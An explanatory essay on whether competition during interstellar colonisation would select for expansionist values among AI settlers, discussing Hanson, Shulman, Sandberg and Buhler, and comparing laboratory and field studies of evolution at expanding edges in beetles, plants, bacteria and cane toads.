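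Luck also affects when the survivors arrive. Suppose the time each generation takes varies randomly, with a standard deviation of ten years. The racers' lead grows in proportion to the number of hops, but the typical random difference between two lines grows only with the square root of that number. The racers' 5.6% advantage produces a lead larger than this difference after about seven hops, but a 0.1% advantage would need about 20,000, far more than the 1,000 in the table. Luck partly cancels out if there are many lines of each type. Even so, Carl Shulman seems right that random variation would outweigh very small differences in speed, especially in a universe where colonists can reach only a finite number of galaxies (Reflective Disequilibrium blog, 2012).

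Speed and chance also both matter when a biological population spreads. In *The rate of beneficial mutations surfing on the wave of a range expansion*, Lehe, Hallatschek and Peliti (2011) simulated a population spreading along a line of habitats. They placed a single mutant at various points and recorded how often its descendants took over the front. Mutants grew faster than the ordinary type where there was room but had no advantage in full habitats. In one case, the ordinary type grew at a rate of 0.10 and the mutants at 0.11, and each habitat had room for 100 individuals. A mutant that started in the crowded region behind the front almost never succeeded. Far ahead of the front, its chance of success levelled off at about 11%. By the formula they fitted to their simulations, such a mutant needs a head start of roughly 20 habitats.

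Few individuals live that far forward, so few mutations occur there, and most successful ones arise in between. A little randomness helped beneficial mutations take over in the simulations, but too much also helps harmful ones. *Life at the front of an expanding population* (Hallatschek, 2008) finds that harmful mutations can temporarily reach unusually high frequencies at a front, and that expanding populations therefore tolerate less mutation.

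New mutations would be rare among AI colonists with well-protected goals, so the head start matters more for the variation that already exists when the first seeds leave. If racers are among the first to go, they are already at the edge, where selection can favour them. Racers that leave a thousand years later with a 1% advantage in speed would need about 100,000 years to catch up with the leaders.

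### The territory behind the edge

The edge is thin, and most of the settled universe will eventually lie far behind it. Hanson's model is less informative about the values that prevail there. In the 1998 paper, colonists who fall behind keep chasing the frontier. They stay longer at each oasis and accept poorer ones as the good ones fill up, but they still care mainly about catching up, because they inherited their preferences from ancestors who won races. Few colonists remain far behind the wave. This suited Hanson's purpose, because it meant that a wave of aliens could have passed our solar system and left little to see.

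The critics on the mailing list thought it absurd that the region behind the leading colonists would stay empty, and by 2008 Hanson had largely accepted that it would be settled. In the later chapter he notes that colonists can occasionally leave a small share of their resources behind and still keep up with the leaders for a long time. If a few colonists stay at each oasis, or even at a few rare ones, their descendants will soon fill the region. Since he assumes that conquering a developed oasis isn't worth the resources it takes, they can keep it. The race selects only weakly against leaving a few colonists behind, so he expects the values of those who stay to be "somewhat arbitrary".

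The example shows how weak this selection can be. If racers leave behind 1% of the resources they would have spent on seeds, they need an extra 0.2 years to replace them, which is 0.2% of a generation. They therefore fall one hop behind only after 500 hops, or about 50,000 years. A civilisation that wants to fill the galaxy with happy people could accept this delay, or avoid it by settling down only where it has already lost the race.

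This weakens the futility argument considerably. Hanson's selection effect determines how the leaders behave while they lead, but not what their descendants later do with the territory, unless living at the edge for thousands of generations has also removed every aim except expansion. *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, an online essay that generalises Hanson's argument, takes it as nearly self-evident that values which favour expansion will gain more territory. But it leaves open how strong the effect is, because civilisations with many different aims could all colonise first and pursue those aims later.

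A second group, with other values, might follow the first wave more slowly and use what it left. Hanson calculates that if this group set out from the same place and travelled at 79% of the first wave's speed, it would have reached about half the volume, since 0.79 cubed is 0.49. He says slower waves are perhaps the paper's most serious omission.

### The crucial era

All of this assumes that nobody has prevented the race. Hanson argues that people can prevent it only during a "crucial era", which begins when competitive interstellar colonisation first becomes possible. At first, if a group leaves without permission, the authorities can later overrun its colonies with richer and more advanced ships, because the economy at home is still growing and its technology is still improving. This threat fades as growth and invention slow.

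Sandberg's formula shows how sharply it fades. Suppose the rebels advance at an average of 20% of light speed, including stops, and have a 100-year head start. Pursuers who average 25% catch them 100 light years from home. Pursuers who average 20.2% catch them after about 10,000 years, some 2,000 light years from home. Pursuers with equal technology never catch up. Once enough colonists with enough different values are out of reach, no central power can reward or punish them, and competition determines what happens at the frontier.

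Colonists may most want to leave just as the crucial era ends. In the 1998 model, the most successful colonists wait until growth at home begins to slow, and that slowdown also makes reprisals difficult. A government that relied on catching rebels later could therefore act too late.

In Hanson's extreme case, preventing the race altogether would require a strong and stable central government to ensure for a million years that all colonists have nearly the same personality, and each colonist to work to stop neighbours, descendants and future selves from deviating. Human minds could hardly manage this, but exact copies of one AI might, and they would keep colonisation slow if they all wanted it to be.

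Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants, but he does not claim that the race is likely. On its own, this estimate implies only that the expected share of such descendants is at least 0.25%. He calls the chapter his best guess, but also offers the analysis as a clear baseline for comparison with other scenarios, even if its assumptions turn out to be badly wrong.

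In a later blog post, *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson expects a future world government to notice the danger. By then it may be managing economic competition, population growth and changes in values at home, and independent colonies could undo all of that. Colonies would be very hard to control because a single group that escapes and keeps expanding can cancel every earlier success. So the authorities may be tempted to ban interstellar colonies beyond some manageable distance. Hanson leaves open whether they would succeed.

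Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes a less drastic solution, in which every probe would carry a superintelligent AI, the nightwatchman, that stays more powerful than anyone else in the colony. It would enforce property rights and any rules against wasteful racing, and would stop probes from leaving the colony unless they carried a copy of it. Enforcement would then not depend on anybody catching offenders millions of years later. Forethought is unsure how much an uncontrolled race would waste, and in particular whether anyone could harvest most of a star's energy quickly enough to speed up probes. But it lists the spread of locust values as one of the risks.

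Forethought acknowledges that the proposal is itself a lock-in. If the rules are too broad and too hard to update, they could end moral progress in every colony at once, and a bug shared by all the nightwatchmen could be disastrous. Forethought therefore wants people to reflect carefully before settling the final rules, which might mean delaying the first launches. Any delay would have to bind everyone able to build a seed.

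## Physical limits on selection during space expansion

Hanson's race rewards speed while it lasts, but the universe limits how long it can last. Carl Shulman, who later co-wrote the Forethought paper on lock-in, relied on this limit in a 2012 reply to Hanson. He imagined two civilisations that start expanding from neighbouring stars at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. If the Locusts were bound to win, the Eudaimonians could do little about it. An even split without waste would be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts.

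### The cost of carrying extra instructions

The Eudaimonians' plan applies the strategy-stealing assumption to space. They race at nearly full speed and start building happy societies only after they have reached the most distant galaxies they can. Until then, their probes differ from the Locusts' only in carrying some extra instructions.

A probe already needs an AI, star maps and designs for a whole industrial economy, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might add a billionth to its data. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so the instructions might slow it by only a trillionth. In the time the Locusts travel 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would fall 0.01 light years behind, which is a delay of about four days at close to the speed of light.

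This guess looks reasonable. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) proposes a 30-gram self-copying machine and notes that a diamond made from two kinds of carbon atom could store 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits per gram. At that density, storing the ten trillion bits used earlier for an AI's goals would add about seven trillionths to the machine's mass. Extra mass also reduces a probe's speed less near the speed of light. At 99% of light speed, a probe that is 1% heavier but launched with the same energy flies only about 0.017% slower.

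Locusts would also burn resources that Eudaimonians want to keep. For example, Locusts that had fallen behind might take apart whole solar systems for a one in ten trillion chance of regaining the lead. Shulman answered that the Eudaimonians would also burn resources this way at first, when a little more speed could still win them many galaxies. They would stop as the reachable universe filled up, since burning the last galaxies to be settled would gain them nothing.

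Hanson replied in the comments that this could work for a group that controlled a large fraction of the initial frontier. It would have to compete as aggressively as everyone else, and use an oasis for its own purposes only after the colony there had fallen too far behind to matter in the race. He thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Another comment pointed out that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience.

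That seems right if the probe's goals are copied exactly. But the plan preserves only the Eudaimonians' share, so if Locusts launch 99% of the first probes, they will probably end up with about 99% of the galaxies.

### How many generations fit into the reachable universe

Space is expanding at an accelerating rate, which puts distant galaxies permanently out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calls the region we could still influence the "affectable universe" and distinguishes it from the much larger region we can observe. About 95% of the galaxies we can see now are already too far away for us ever to affect. Sandberg puts the limit for travel at the speed of light at roughly 5 billion parsecs (16 billion light years) in today's distances.

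The number of replication generations over that distance depends on how far settlers travel before they stop to build new probes:

| Length of one hop | Generations over 16 billion light years |
|---|---|
| 10 light years | 1.6 billion |
| 1 million light years | 16,000 |
| Direct flight to each galaxy | 1 or 2 |

The first figure is too high for any realistic race. Settlers who average a fifth of light speed, like the 50-year colonists in the previous section, would get only about 3 billion light years before the expansion of the universe carried everything else out of reach. With hops of 20 light years, that is about 150 million generations. Settlers also can't make short hops between galaxies, where there are few stars to stop at. Crossing the Milky Way, about 100,000 light years wide, takes 10,000 hops of 10 light years, but the jump to the next galaxy is much longer.

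Ten thousand generations are still plenty for selection, since even a 0.1% advantage puts a type one hop ahead after about 1,000 generations. The Eudaimonians would still be safe, because a handicap of one trillionth would leave them less than 0.002 hops behind after 1.6 billion hops. The number of generations matters for settlers who can't or won't copy the Locusts so closely.

The number of generations also affects whether the Eudaimonians' instructions survive. Shulman expected error correction to make mutation far rarer than in living things. But suppose that in each generation one line of settlers in a million loses the instruction to stop racing, perhaps through a careless redesign. After two generations almost every line still has it, and after 16,000 generations 98.4% do. After 1.6 billion generations, practically none do. For half the lines to keep the instruction that long, the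 chance of losing it would have to be below about one in 2.3 billion per generation. Error correction can easily achieve that for a stored file, but it's less clear that an AI can do so while redesigning itself.

### Direct flights to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that probes could fly directly to distant targets instead of travelling in short hops. In their plan, machines take Mercury apart in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. In one version, the swarm then launches two probes at each of 760 million galaxies, at 80% of light speed, using six hours of the sun's output. Each probe that arrives builds its own swarm and sends probes to nearly all the stars in its galaxy at once. Two or three generations of probes would be enough to settle almost every reachable star.

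Selection can't accumulate much in three generations. A type with a 10% advantage in each generation would increase its numbers relative to its rivals by a factor of only 1.33 over all three. To go from 1% of the population to half, it would have to leave about 4.6 times as many successors as its rivals in every generation.

In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumes that our descendants can't build a seed that travels a million light years reliably and rapidly in one trip, because seeds fail more often the farther they fly. At 99% of light speed, the trip would take about 142,000 years by the seed's own clock, and the seed would still have to work when it arrived.

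Armstrong and Sandberg consider collisions with dust the main danger. Their estimates imply that a probe with a cross-section of one square centimetre, flying at 99% of light speed, would hit a fatal grain about once every 3.8 billion light years in intergalactic space. Forty probes per galaxy would then be enough to reach even the farthest ones. Dust is much denser inside galaxies, so they acknowledge that the launches may have to start from staging posts outside the Milky Way. They also assume that a dormant machine can last for billions of years, which nobody has tested.

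I would therefore not treat either assumption as settled, but Hanson's has an awkward consequence.

  

The Andromeda galaxy is 2.5 million light years away, so settlers who can't cross a million light years in one trip would have trouble getting there, except perhaps by way of dwarf galaxies and stray stars. This limit would create the thousands of short hops over which selection could act, but it would also confine most of the race to our own galaxy and its neighbours.

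Direct flights don't end competition, though. Sandberg calculates that if two groups start from the same place at the same time, the one with more resources can win every galaxy it wants by sending slightly faster probes to the same targets. Over a billion light years, a probe that is faster by one billionth arrives about a year earlier. The Eudaimonians' handicap of a trillionth delays them by about nine hours over the same distance, so they could make up for it by launching the day before.

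Near the speed of light, large amounts of extra fuel add little speed. With perfect conversion of matter into energy, a group that uses half its mass as fuel and half as probes can reach 87% of light speed. Using 90% as fuel gives 99.5%, and using 99% gives 99.995%. Dust and radiation also limit speed, and once two competing groups have both reached that limit, the winner depends on luck. Sandberg concludes that powering even a very fast expansion would take only a small part of the resources within reach, but he warns that conflicts or bad rules at the start could cause enormous waste.

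A group might also arrive sooner by stopping once near home to gather resources. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources flies straight to a target 200 light years away and arrives after 240 years. The weaker group would need 361 years flying straight, but could arrive after 214 if it first gathered resources from nearby stars. Settlers could therefore have a competitive reason to add a generation or two to the direct plan, but not thousands.

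If settlers spread by short hops, selection might change their values a great deal along the way, whatever the first settlers wanted. But if they fly directly to their destinations, the outcome depends mostly on who has the resources when the launches begin. Selection would then have to happen before departure to matter, and a lock-in on Earth could determine what happens in billions of galaxies.

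### How a faster line spreads sideways

When settlers expand in short hops, a faster lineage soon leads in its own direction, but it still has to take over the rest of the frontier. Suppose settlers spread outwards from one point at speed v₀, forming a circular frontier. When the circle's radius is r₀, a faster lineage with speed v₁ appears at one point on it. Neither group can enter territory the other has settled.

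While the slower frontier moves outwards by a small distance dr, the faster line can travel farther in the same time, so it moves outwards by dr and also sideways. If it gains a small angle dφ, it moves sideways by r dφ. By Pythagoras's theorem, its path has length √(dr² + (r dφ)²). Both journeys take the same time:

dr / v₀ = √(dr² + (r dφ)²) / v₁

Solving for dφ and adding up the small steps gives the angle gained on each side:

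φ = √((v₁/v₀)² − 1) × ln(r/r₀)

The faster line encloses its rivals when it has gained 180 degrees on each side. If it moves at the speed of light and they move at 90% of that speed, this happens once the radius has grown about 660-fold, for example from 10 light years to 6,600. If the rivals move at 99% of light speed, the radius must grow nearly 4 billion-fold. Starting from the same 10 light years, it would have to reach about 38 billion light years, more than twice the reachable distance.

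Korolev, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Selective sweeps in growing microbial colonies*, derived the same formula for microbes growing on a Petri dish. The boundary between the two types is a logarithmic spiral, the curve of a nautilus shell. They tested the theory with strains of baker's yeast that grew at different rates, and it described the patterns well. They also report a similar spiral in a bacterial colony, where a faster type had arisen by chance during the experiment (supplementary information, 2012). The formula applies only once the faster type is established, so it leaves out the early period when chance can eliminate that type.

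Enclosure is a demanding standard, because a faster line can take most of the frontier without surrounding its rivals. In three dimensions the line spreads by the same angle in every direction over a sphere. The table shows its share of the frontier when the radius has grown from 10 light years to 16 billion:

| Rivals' speed (fraction of light speed) | Growth in radius needed for enclosure | Final share, starting from one point | Final share, starting from half |
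|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 660-fold | All | All |
| 99% | 3.8 billion-fold | 99.6% | All |
| 99.9% | 10<sup>30</sup>-fold | 21% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 10<sup>96</sup>-fold | 2.2% | 65% |
| One trillionth below light speed | 10<sup>965,000</sup>-fold | Almost none | 50.0015% |

A 1% difference in speed is therefore enough to give the faster settlers almost everything, even though the universe is too small for them to enclose the slower ones completely from a single point. A difference of 0.01% leaves the slower settlers with a good share. By this formula, a handicap of one trillionth would hardly move the boundary even after a trillion trillion light years, the distance at which Shulman thought it would become overwhelming. If so, his Eudaimonians would be safe from enclosure even in a universe far larger than ours.

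Because the angle gained depends on the logarithm of the radius, a faster line gains as much angle while the frontier grows from 10 to 100 light years as it does while the frontier grows from 1 billion to 10 billion. A line with a 1% speed advantage that appears when the radius is a million light years ends up with about 40% of the frontier, instead of the 99.6% it would have gained by appearing early.

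These figures assume static, flat space with evenly spread places to settle. The expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies around it, and slower settlers run out of reachable territory sooner. The figures also assume that nobody can cross a rival's territory, which is a more serious simplification. This is true of yeast cells, but space is mostly empty, and a probe with enough range could fly past occupied stars. A faster group that can do this doesn't need to spread sideways, because it can reach every unclaimed galaxy first.

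### Values that can't be postponed

*The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, a 2023 essay by Buhler, describes selection both between and within civilisations. Civilisations that care more about expansion should gain more territory than others, and agents who care more about it should gain more power within their own civilisation. Buhler expects selection within civilisations to be much stronger because there is more room for competition there, but an early lock-in would stop it and leave only selection between civilisations.

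Buhler gives two reasons why selection within a civilisation might be stronger than it seems. Transformative AI could speed it up, and agents struggling to keep up in a space race won't be free to value almost anything they like, as many people are today. He accepts that Shulman's argument could greatly weaken the effect, but thinks the argument is very much open to challenge.

One commenter guessed that both effects are weak, noting that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem more expansionist than average, but not drastically more. Buhler answered that the real race hasn't begun. He imagined "pure grabbers", who want to expand at any cost, and "safe grabbers", who want to expand only if they can do it safely. The safe grabbers might race separately and lose, or they might join the pure grabbers' project to make it safer and get pushed out for slowing it down.

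This example is a harder case for Shulman than the Locusts. A Eudaimonian can postpone happiness until the race is over, but a safe grabber can't postpone safety, because the race itself creates the danger. Another commenter suggested a similar case, in which the only route to the most advanced technology involves creating computer programs that suffer. Civilisations that refused to create them would fall behind. If there were other routes to the same technology, they might lose little by refusing.

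The size of these handicaps is unknown. If safety checks add 1% to the length of each generation, short-hop settlers who insist on them fall one hop behind after about 100 hops. If everyone can fly at very nearly the speed of light and rarely needs to stop, a civilisation mildly interested in expansion would spread almost as fast as a fanatical one.

### Attacks on settled systems

The Eudaimonians' plan, like any plan to grow first and spend later, works only if territory becomes easier to hold than to take. A commenter on Shulman's post argued that otherwise everyone might have to put all their resources into attack or defence just to survive.

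Shulman replied that interstellar distances are large. He conceded that the need for defence could disrupt very long-term plans, such as waiting trillions of years for the universe to cool so that the same energy can power more computation. But he said settlers who feared an attack could use their resources quickly and still get some of the value they wanted.

Sandberg offers another reason to expect few invasions. A civilisation that can convert matter into energy can threaten to destroy its resources before an invader gets them, so the invader would lose whatever it used in the attack. The threat deters only invaders who want the resources. It may also be less credible from Eudaimonians than from Locusts, because Eudaimonians would have to destroy the homes of the people they care about, whereas Locusts have nothing there to protect.

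Hanson also assumes defence dominance, but he allows that long-range weapons might need few resources to destroy a developed oasis. Destroying an oasis wouldn't by itself give Locusts more territory, so it would help them little unless they could resettle the ruins.

### The edge and the interior

Locusts might lead the race but not hold most of the territory afterwards. In March 1998, Wei Dai asked on a mailing list whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long, but said that somebody would have to work out a model to be sure.

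His 2008 chapter partly answers this. If settlers can hold an oasis indefinitely, a type's share of the interior depends on how common its ancestors were at the edge and how often they left settlers behind. Suppose one type leaves settlers at one oasis in 100 and another at one in 1,000, and both kinds of settler then fill the surrounding space equally fast. If the second type outnumbered the first five to one at the edge, the first would still get twice as much of the interior. Locusts who always burned everything and moved on would get none of it, because they would leave no settlers behind.

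In a yeast colony, cells behind the expanding front run out of nutrients and stop growing, so the interior preserves a record of which strains were at the front as it passed. Star systems would keep a similar record if nobody could conquer them and their inhabitants' values stayed fixed. But Korolev and colleagues' model also allows for a strain that spreads faster into empty space and then loses to its rival under crowded conditions. Losing when crowded hardly matters in yeast, because the strains meet only along narrow boundaries. It could matter more among AI systems that share a star system for billions of years, where selection might favour durability and efficient use of materials over speed.

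One critic of Buhler's work argues that selection can't be extremely strong at every level at once, because a civilisation can't use the same surplus for both expansion and internal competition. The critic also argues that if values hardly change, the settlers at the edge will be no more expansionist than the most expansionist of the first colonists, who may not have been very extreme. But if values change enough for the race to produce true Locusts, the values of the Locusts' descendants can change again once the race has moved on.

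## Experiments and field studies of evolution at expanding edges

Estimates of how fast selection works at a space frontier all rest on models, because nobody has seen AI systems settle a galaxy. But biologists have tracked beetles, plants, bacteria and toads as they spread into empty territory. In the best experiments, they also prevented evolution in some of the populations to measure how much it sped up the spread of the others.

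### The speed of a spreading population

A population spreads because its members scatter at random and then multiply where they land. The best-known formula for the speed of its front is

speed = 2 × √(r × D)

Here *r* is the growth rate where there is plenty of room, and *D*, the diffusion coefficient, measures how quickly random movement scatters individuals. *Selective sweep probabilities in spatially expanding populations* (Stein, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) associates the formula with the mathematicians Fisher and Kolmogorov.

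The gut bacterium *E. coli*, for example, swims in a nearly straight line for about a second, at about 20 micrometres per second, then tumbles and sets off in a random direction. According to *Methods to Evaluate Bacterial Motility and Its Role in Bacterial–Host Interactions*, the diffusion coefficient of such a swimmer is a third of its speed squared, multiplied by the duration of each straight run. For *E. coli*, that is about 133 square micrometres per second. If the bacteria double every 35 minutes, their front advances about 1.5 mm an hour, whereas a cell that never turned would cover 72 mm in that time.

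Because of the square root, doubling the growth rate makes the front only 41% faster, while doubling the swimming speed quadruples *D* and so doubles the front's speed. Evolution can therefore speed up an expansion by improving either movement or growth, but a given percentage increase in swimming speed has a larger effect than the same increase in growth rate.

### Sorting, selection at low density and gene surfing

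In *Rapid trait evolution drives increased speed and variance in experimental range expansions*, Weiss-Lehman, Hufbauer and Melbourne (2017) distinguish three processes that can change movement and growth at an expanding edge, even if the new territory is just like the old.

Spatial sorting gathers the farthest travellers at the front, as in Hanson's race. In a sexual species, they then mate mostly with one another, so their offspring can inherit a tendency to travel from both parents. The offspring that travel farthest then form the next edge. This can happen even if good travellers leave no more offspring than others do. Shine, Alford and colleagues (2021), in *Increased rates of dispersal of free-ranging cane toads (Rhinella marina)*, call it a race between genetic variants through space, rather than through time as in ordinary selection.

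Selection also depends on population density. The front has plenty of food and few competitors, so selection there should favour fast breeding, while in the crowded interior it should favour the ability to compete.

Gene surfing depends on chance. Suppose 5% of a population carries a slightly harmful variant, and a single individual founds each new settlement at the edge. Each founder has a 5% chance of carrying the variant. If one does, its descendants may inherit the variant and still spread, because fitter competitors are stuck behind them. Harmful variants can therefore become common at the edge, and helpful ones can disappear.

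The first two processes should make an expansion faster, while gene surfing should slow its growth and make each expansion turn out differently. Researchers couldn't tell from theory alone which effect would be larger, because most models assumed that offspring inherit their parents' tendency to travel exactly, which isn't true of real animals, and because chance has the most influence where there are fewest individuals.

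### Two beetle experiments with shuffled controls

Ochocki and Miller (2017), in *Rapid evolution of dispersal ability makes biological invasions faster and more variable*, tested this with bean beetles. They set up 18 rows of Petri dishes joined by short tubes, with seven black-eyed peas in each dish, and released 50 beetles at one end of each row. Once per generation, the beetles had two hours to walk through the tubes. They then mated and laid eggs on the peas, and the next generation was ready to walk 30 days later.

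In nine of the rows, Ochocki and Miller prevented spatial evolution by shuffling the beetles. After each walk they counted the males and females in every dish, mixed all the beetles in the row, and refilled each dish with the same number of each sex, chosen at random. The front stayed where the best walkers had taken it, but the beetles there were a random sample of the population. Births, deaths and movement continued as before.

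After ten generations, the nine unshuffled populations had spread 8.9% farther on average than the shuffled ones, a lead of slightly less than one generation's travel. That is close to the one-hop lead that gives a faster line of space colonists first choice of the next oasis. When Ochocki and Miller raised descendants of both groups under the same conditions, those from the unshuffled fronts walked farther but didn't breed faster.

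The unshuffled populations also varied more in speed. Their variance was 41 times as large, so a typical population was more than six times as far from its group's average. Most of them spread faster than most of the shuffled populations, but the two slowest of all 18 were unshuffled. Ochocki and Miller suspect that gene surfing caused the variation, because often only one or two beetles founded the leading dish. In some rows the beetles evolved to walk much farther, and in others slightly less far. Shuffling brought a new sample of beetles to the front every generation, so the effects of an unlucky sample couldn't last.

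Weiss-Lehman and colleagues ran a similar experiment on red flour beetles, with 60 rows of flour-filled boxes, 20 founders in each row and eight 35-day generations. They lost three rows to laboratory accidents. The unshuffled populations spread 6% faster than the shuffled ones (95% confidence interval 1.3% to 11.6%), and the variance in how far they spread was almost twice as large.

The beetles had changed much more than their speed suggests. Under uncrowded conditions, the offspring of edge beetles dispersed 92% more than the offspring of beetles from the core, where the expansion had started. They dispersed only 35% more than the offspring of shuffled beetles, and the confidence interval for that figure just includes zero. So part of the 92% difference may come from changes in the core, where beetles that tend to stay put accumulate. Edge beetles also had a growth rate 9.9% lower than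 shuffled ones.

The wave-speed formula helps explain why the front gained so little. A 9.9% lower growth rate alone would slow the front by about 5%. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues combined this with the increase in dispersal and calculated that the front could speed up by at most 13%. They expected the real gain to be smaller, because the differences built up gradually over the eight generations. Beetles in the more crowded boxes just behind the edge also contributed to the advance, and crowding removed most of the difference in dispersal.

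Slower growth is the opposite of what selection at low density should produce. Edge populations that dispersed more didn't grow noticeably more slowly than other edge populations, which counts against the idea that good travellers have less energy left for eggs. Weiss-Lehman and colleagues therefore consider gene surfing a possible explanation, and later genetic evidence supports it. Tittes, Weiss-Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *Evolution is more repeatable in the introduction than range expansion phase*, analysed DNA from 37 of the rows. Parts of the genome that usually change little over long periods had changed more at the edge, which suggests that selection was removing harmful variants less effectively there. Evolution was also less repeatable at the edge than in populations that were only adapting to the laboratory.

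Both experiments show that the population at an expanding edge can change measurably within ten generations. But the bean beetles started with a lot of genetic variation, because Ochocki and Miller had crossed ten lineages from different parts of the world to make up for inbreeding in the laboratory. In a more uniform population, sorting would have had less variation to act on.

### Clonal plants and gaps between habitats

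Sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents in every generation, whereas a program that copies itself passes on everything together. For a closer parallel to such a program, Williams, Kendall and Levine (2016), in *Rapid evolution accelerates plant population spread in fragmented experimental landscapes*, used 14 strains of thale cress, a small weed that almost always pollinates itself, so each strain effectively reproduced as a clone. The plants spread along rows of pots for six generations. In the control rows, they replaced each new generation of seedlings in every pot with the same number of random plants from the original seed mixture, which prevented any strain from becoming more common.

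Rows had either no gaps between the pots or gaps of 4, 8 or 12 times the average distance a seed travelled. Without gaps, the evolving populations spread 11% farther than the controls, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance (P = 0.06). With the widest gaps, they spread three times as far as the controls. Wider gaps slowed the controls, but the evolving populations crossed the widest gaps about as quickly as the narrowest.

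The mix of strains at the front changed about as much in the continuous rows as in the rows with gaps, but in the continuous rows the change had little effect on how fast the plants spread. Wider gaps favoured taller plants, whose seeds tended to travel farther. Strong competitors became more common in every row, but Williams and colleagues argue that this helped the plants spread more where there were gaps, since a pot may have to fill up with plants before one of their seeds gets across.

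Hanson's model of space colonisation, with its rich oases in an empty desert, resembles the rows with gaps more than the continuous ones. But the threefold difference doesn't transfer directly, because only an exceptional plant seed can cross a gap of 12 average flights, whereas space colonists can design every seed for the distance it has to travel. Selection would affect speed most if the gaps were almost as wide as any seed could be built to cross.

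Unlike the beetles, the evolving plant populations also varied less than the controls in how far they spread. Ochocki and Miller suggest this is because the plants were clonal. If strains don't interbreed, the fastest is likely to take over the front in every row, so the rows end up alike.

Chance still affected which plants won. The strains at the front differed between replicates more than expected from random sampling, especially in the continuous rows, apparently because strains that got ahead early by luck stayed ahead. The speed of the expansion was therefore more predictable than which strains led it. If the strains had been AI systems with different values, measuring only how far they had spread would not have shown which values were at the front.

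Clonal reproduction doesn't guarantee a predictable speed either. Duckweed reproduces mostly by budding, but in *Range expansion is both slower and more variable with rapid evolution*, Usui and Angert (2024) found that evolution made its expansion across a temperature gradient slower and less predictable. In *How Evolution Modifies the Variability of Range Expansion*, Williams, Hufbauer and Miller propose that the number of individuals at the edge may matter too, not just how they reproduce. A clone that is faster on average can still lose if only a few individuals lead the expansion.

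### Bacteria and new mutations

The beetle and plant experiments were too short for new mutations to contribute much, but bacteria can go through ten generations in half a day. In *Environment determines evolutionary trajectory in a constrained phenotypic space* (2017), Fraebel, Mickalide and colleagues placed *E. coli* at the centre of a plate of soft agar. The cells used up the nutrients around them and swam outwards towards more, forming a growing disc. After 12 hours the experimenters took cells from eight points around the edge and used them to start a new plate.

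Each round took 10 to 12 generations. After five rounds in a rich medium, the front moved nearly 50% faster, or about 0.7% per generation. When the experimenters instead grew the original strain for 200 generations in well-mixed liquid and then tested it on a plate, its front was only 3.5% faster.

Most of this apparent acceleration reflects a difference in which traits selection favored, since swimming well is little use to a cell in well-mixed liquid. A poorer medium gives a fairer comparison, because there the front sped up mainly through the evolution of faster growth, which helps in liquid too. In that medium, the edge populations became about three times as fast in under 100 generations, and the liquid populations about twice as fast in 120. That is at least 1.1% per generation at the edge against roughly 0.6% in liquid, so improvement was about twice as fast at the edge, or somewhat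 more.

In the rich medium, the bacteria evolved to swim faster but grow more slowly, and in the poor medium they evolved to grow faster but swim more slowly. Fraebel and colleagues traced this trade-off to mutations that improved one ability at the expense of the other. *Role of a single MCP in evolutionary adaptation of Shewanella putrefaciens* reports that another swimming bacterium also spread much farther after 14 rounds of selection from the edge.

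New mutations can also get in one another's way. Stein and colleagues consider a population that expands at a constant speed while a fitter mutant spreads through it from within. The mutant takes over completely only if no equally good mutant appears elsewhere first. In three dimensions, the chance of a complete takeover is at most about

((mutant's speed − population's speed) / mutant's speed)³

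A mutant that spreads twice as fast as the population expands has at most a 12.5% chance, and one that spreads only 10% faster has less than a 0.1% chance. The mutation rate makes no difference, because a higher rate produces rivals sooner but also produces the first mutant sooner, when there is less territory to take over.

So even if expansionist AI systems eventually replaced all the others, they would probably descend from several independent lines, which might share no values except expansion. The calculation also assumes that a mutant can displace the existing type from occupied territory. If settlers can easily defend their territory, a late mutant can spread only into empty space.

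### Cane toads in Australia

In 1935, people took 101 cane toads from Hawai'i to Queensland, in north-eastern Australia, bred them, and released the offspring to eat insects that damaged sugar cane. The toads have been spreading west since. Hudson, McCurry and colleagues (2016), in *Constructing an Invasion Machine*, report that the front sped up from about 15 to 60 km a year over about 80 years, which is an average increase of about 1.7% a year.

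Shine and colleagues combined 44 radio-tracking studies of 650 toads and found that daily movement rose from about 20 metres to about 200 as toads spread across tropical Australia. Toads in French Guiana, part of the species' native range, are fairly sedentary, like those in the long-settled parts of Australia. The difference must therefore have arisen because toads at the front became faster, not because toads in the long-settled areas became slower.

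To test whether toads at the front travel farther simply because conditions there encourage it, biologists have bred toads from both ends of the Australian range and raised the offspring under the same conditions. According to Hudson and colleagues, the offspring inherit their parents' rate of dispersal and their tendency to travel in straight lines. Toads at the front also have wider forelimbs and 12.5% shorter shin bones. These changes seem to suit a long series of short hops better than single large leaps.

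The evidence on jumping is less consistent. Hudson, Vidal-García and colleagues (2020), in *The accelerating anuran*, filmed 174 wild toads and 137 raised in captivity. Many differences in body shape persisted in the captive-raised toads, which is evidence that they are inherited. But wild females from the front reached higher speeds in a jump than wild females from the long-settled area, while captive-raised females showed the opposite pattern. Inherited differences in daily travel therefore don't depend on a simple improvement in jumping.

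Selection on Australia's toads probably worked mainly on standing variation that they brought with them, even though the whole population descends from about a hundred animals. In *Similar Habitat Gradients Across Native and Invasive Ranges Elicit Divergent Evolutionary Responses*, Cheung, Edwards and colleagues (2026) found that nearly 80% of the genetic variants whose frequencies differ unusually strongly between eastern and western Australian toads also exist in the native range. Some of these variants may help toads survive in the dry west instead of helping them travel, so the figure isn't specific to dispersal.

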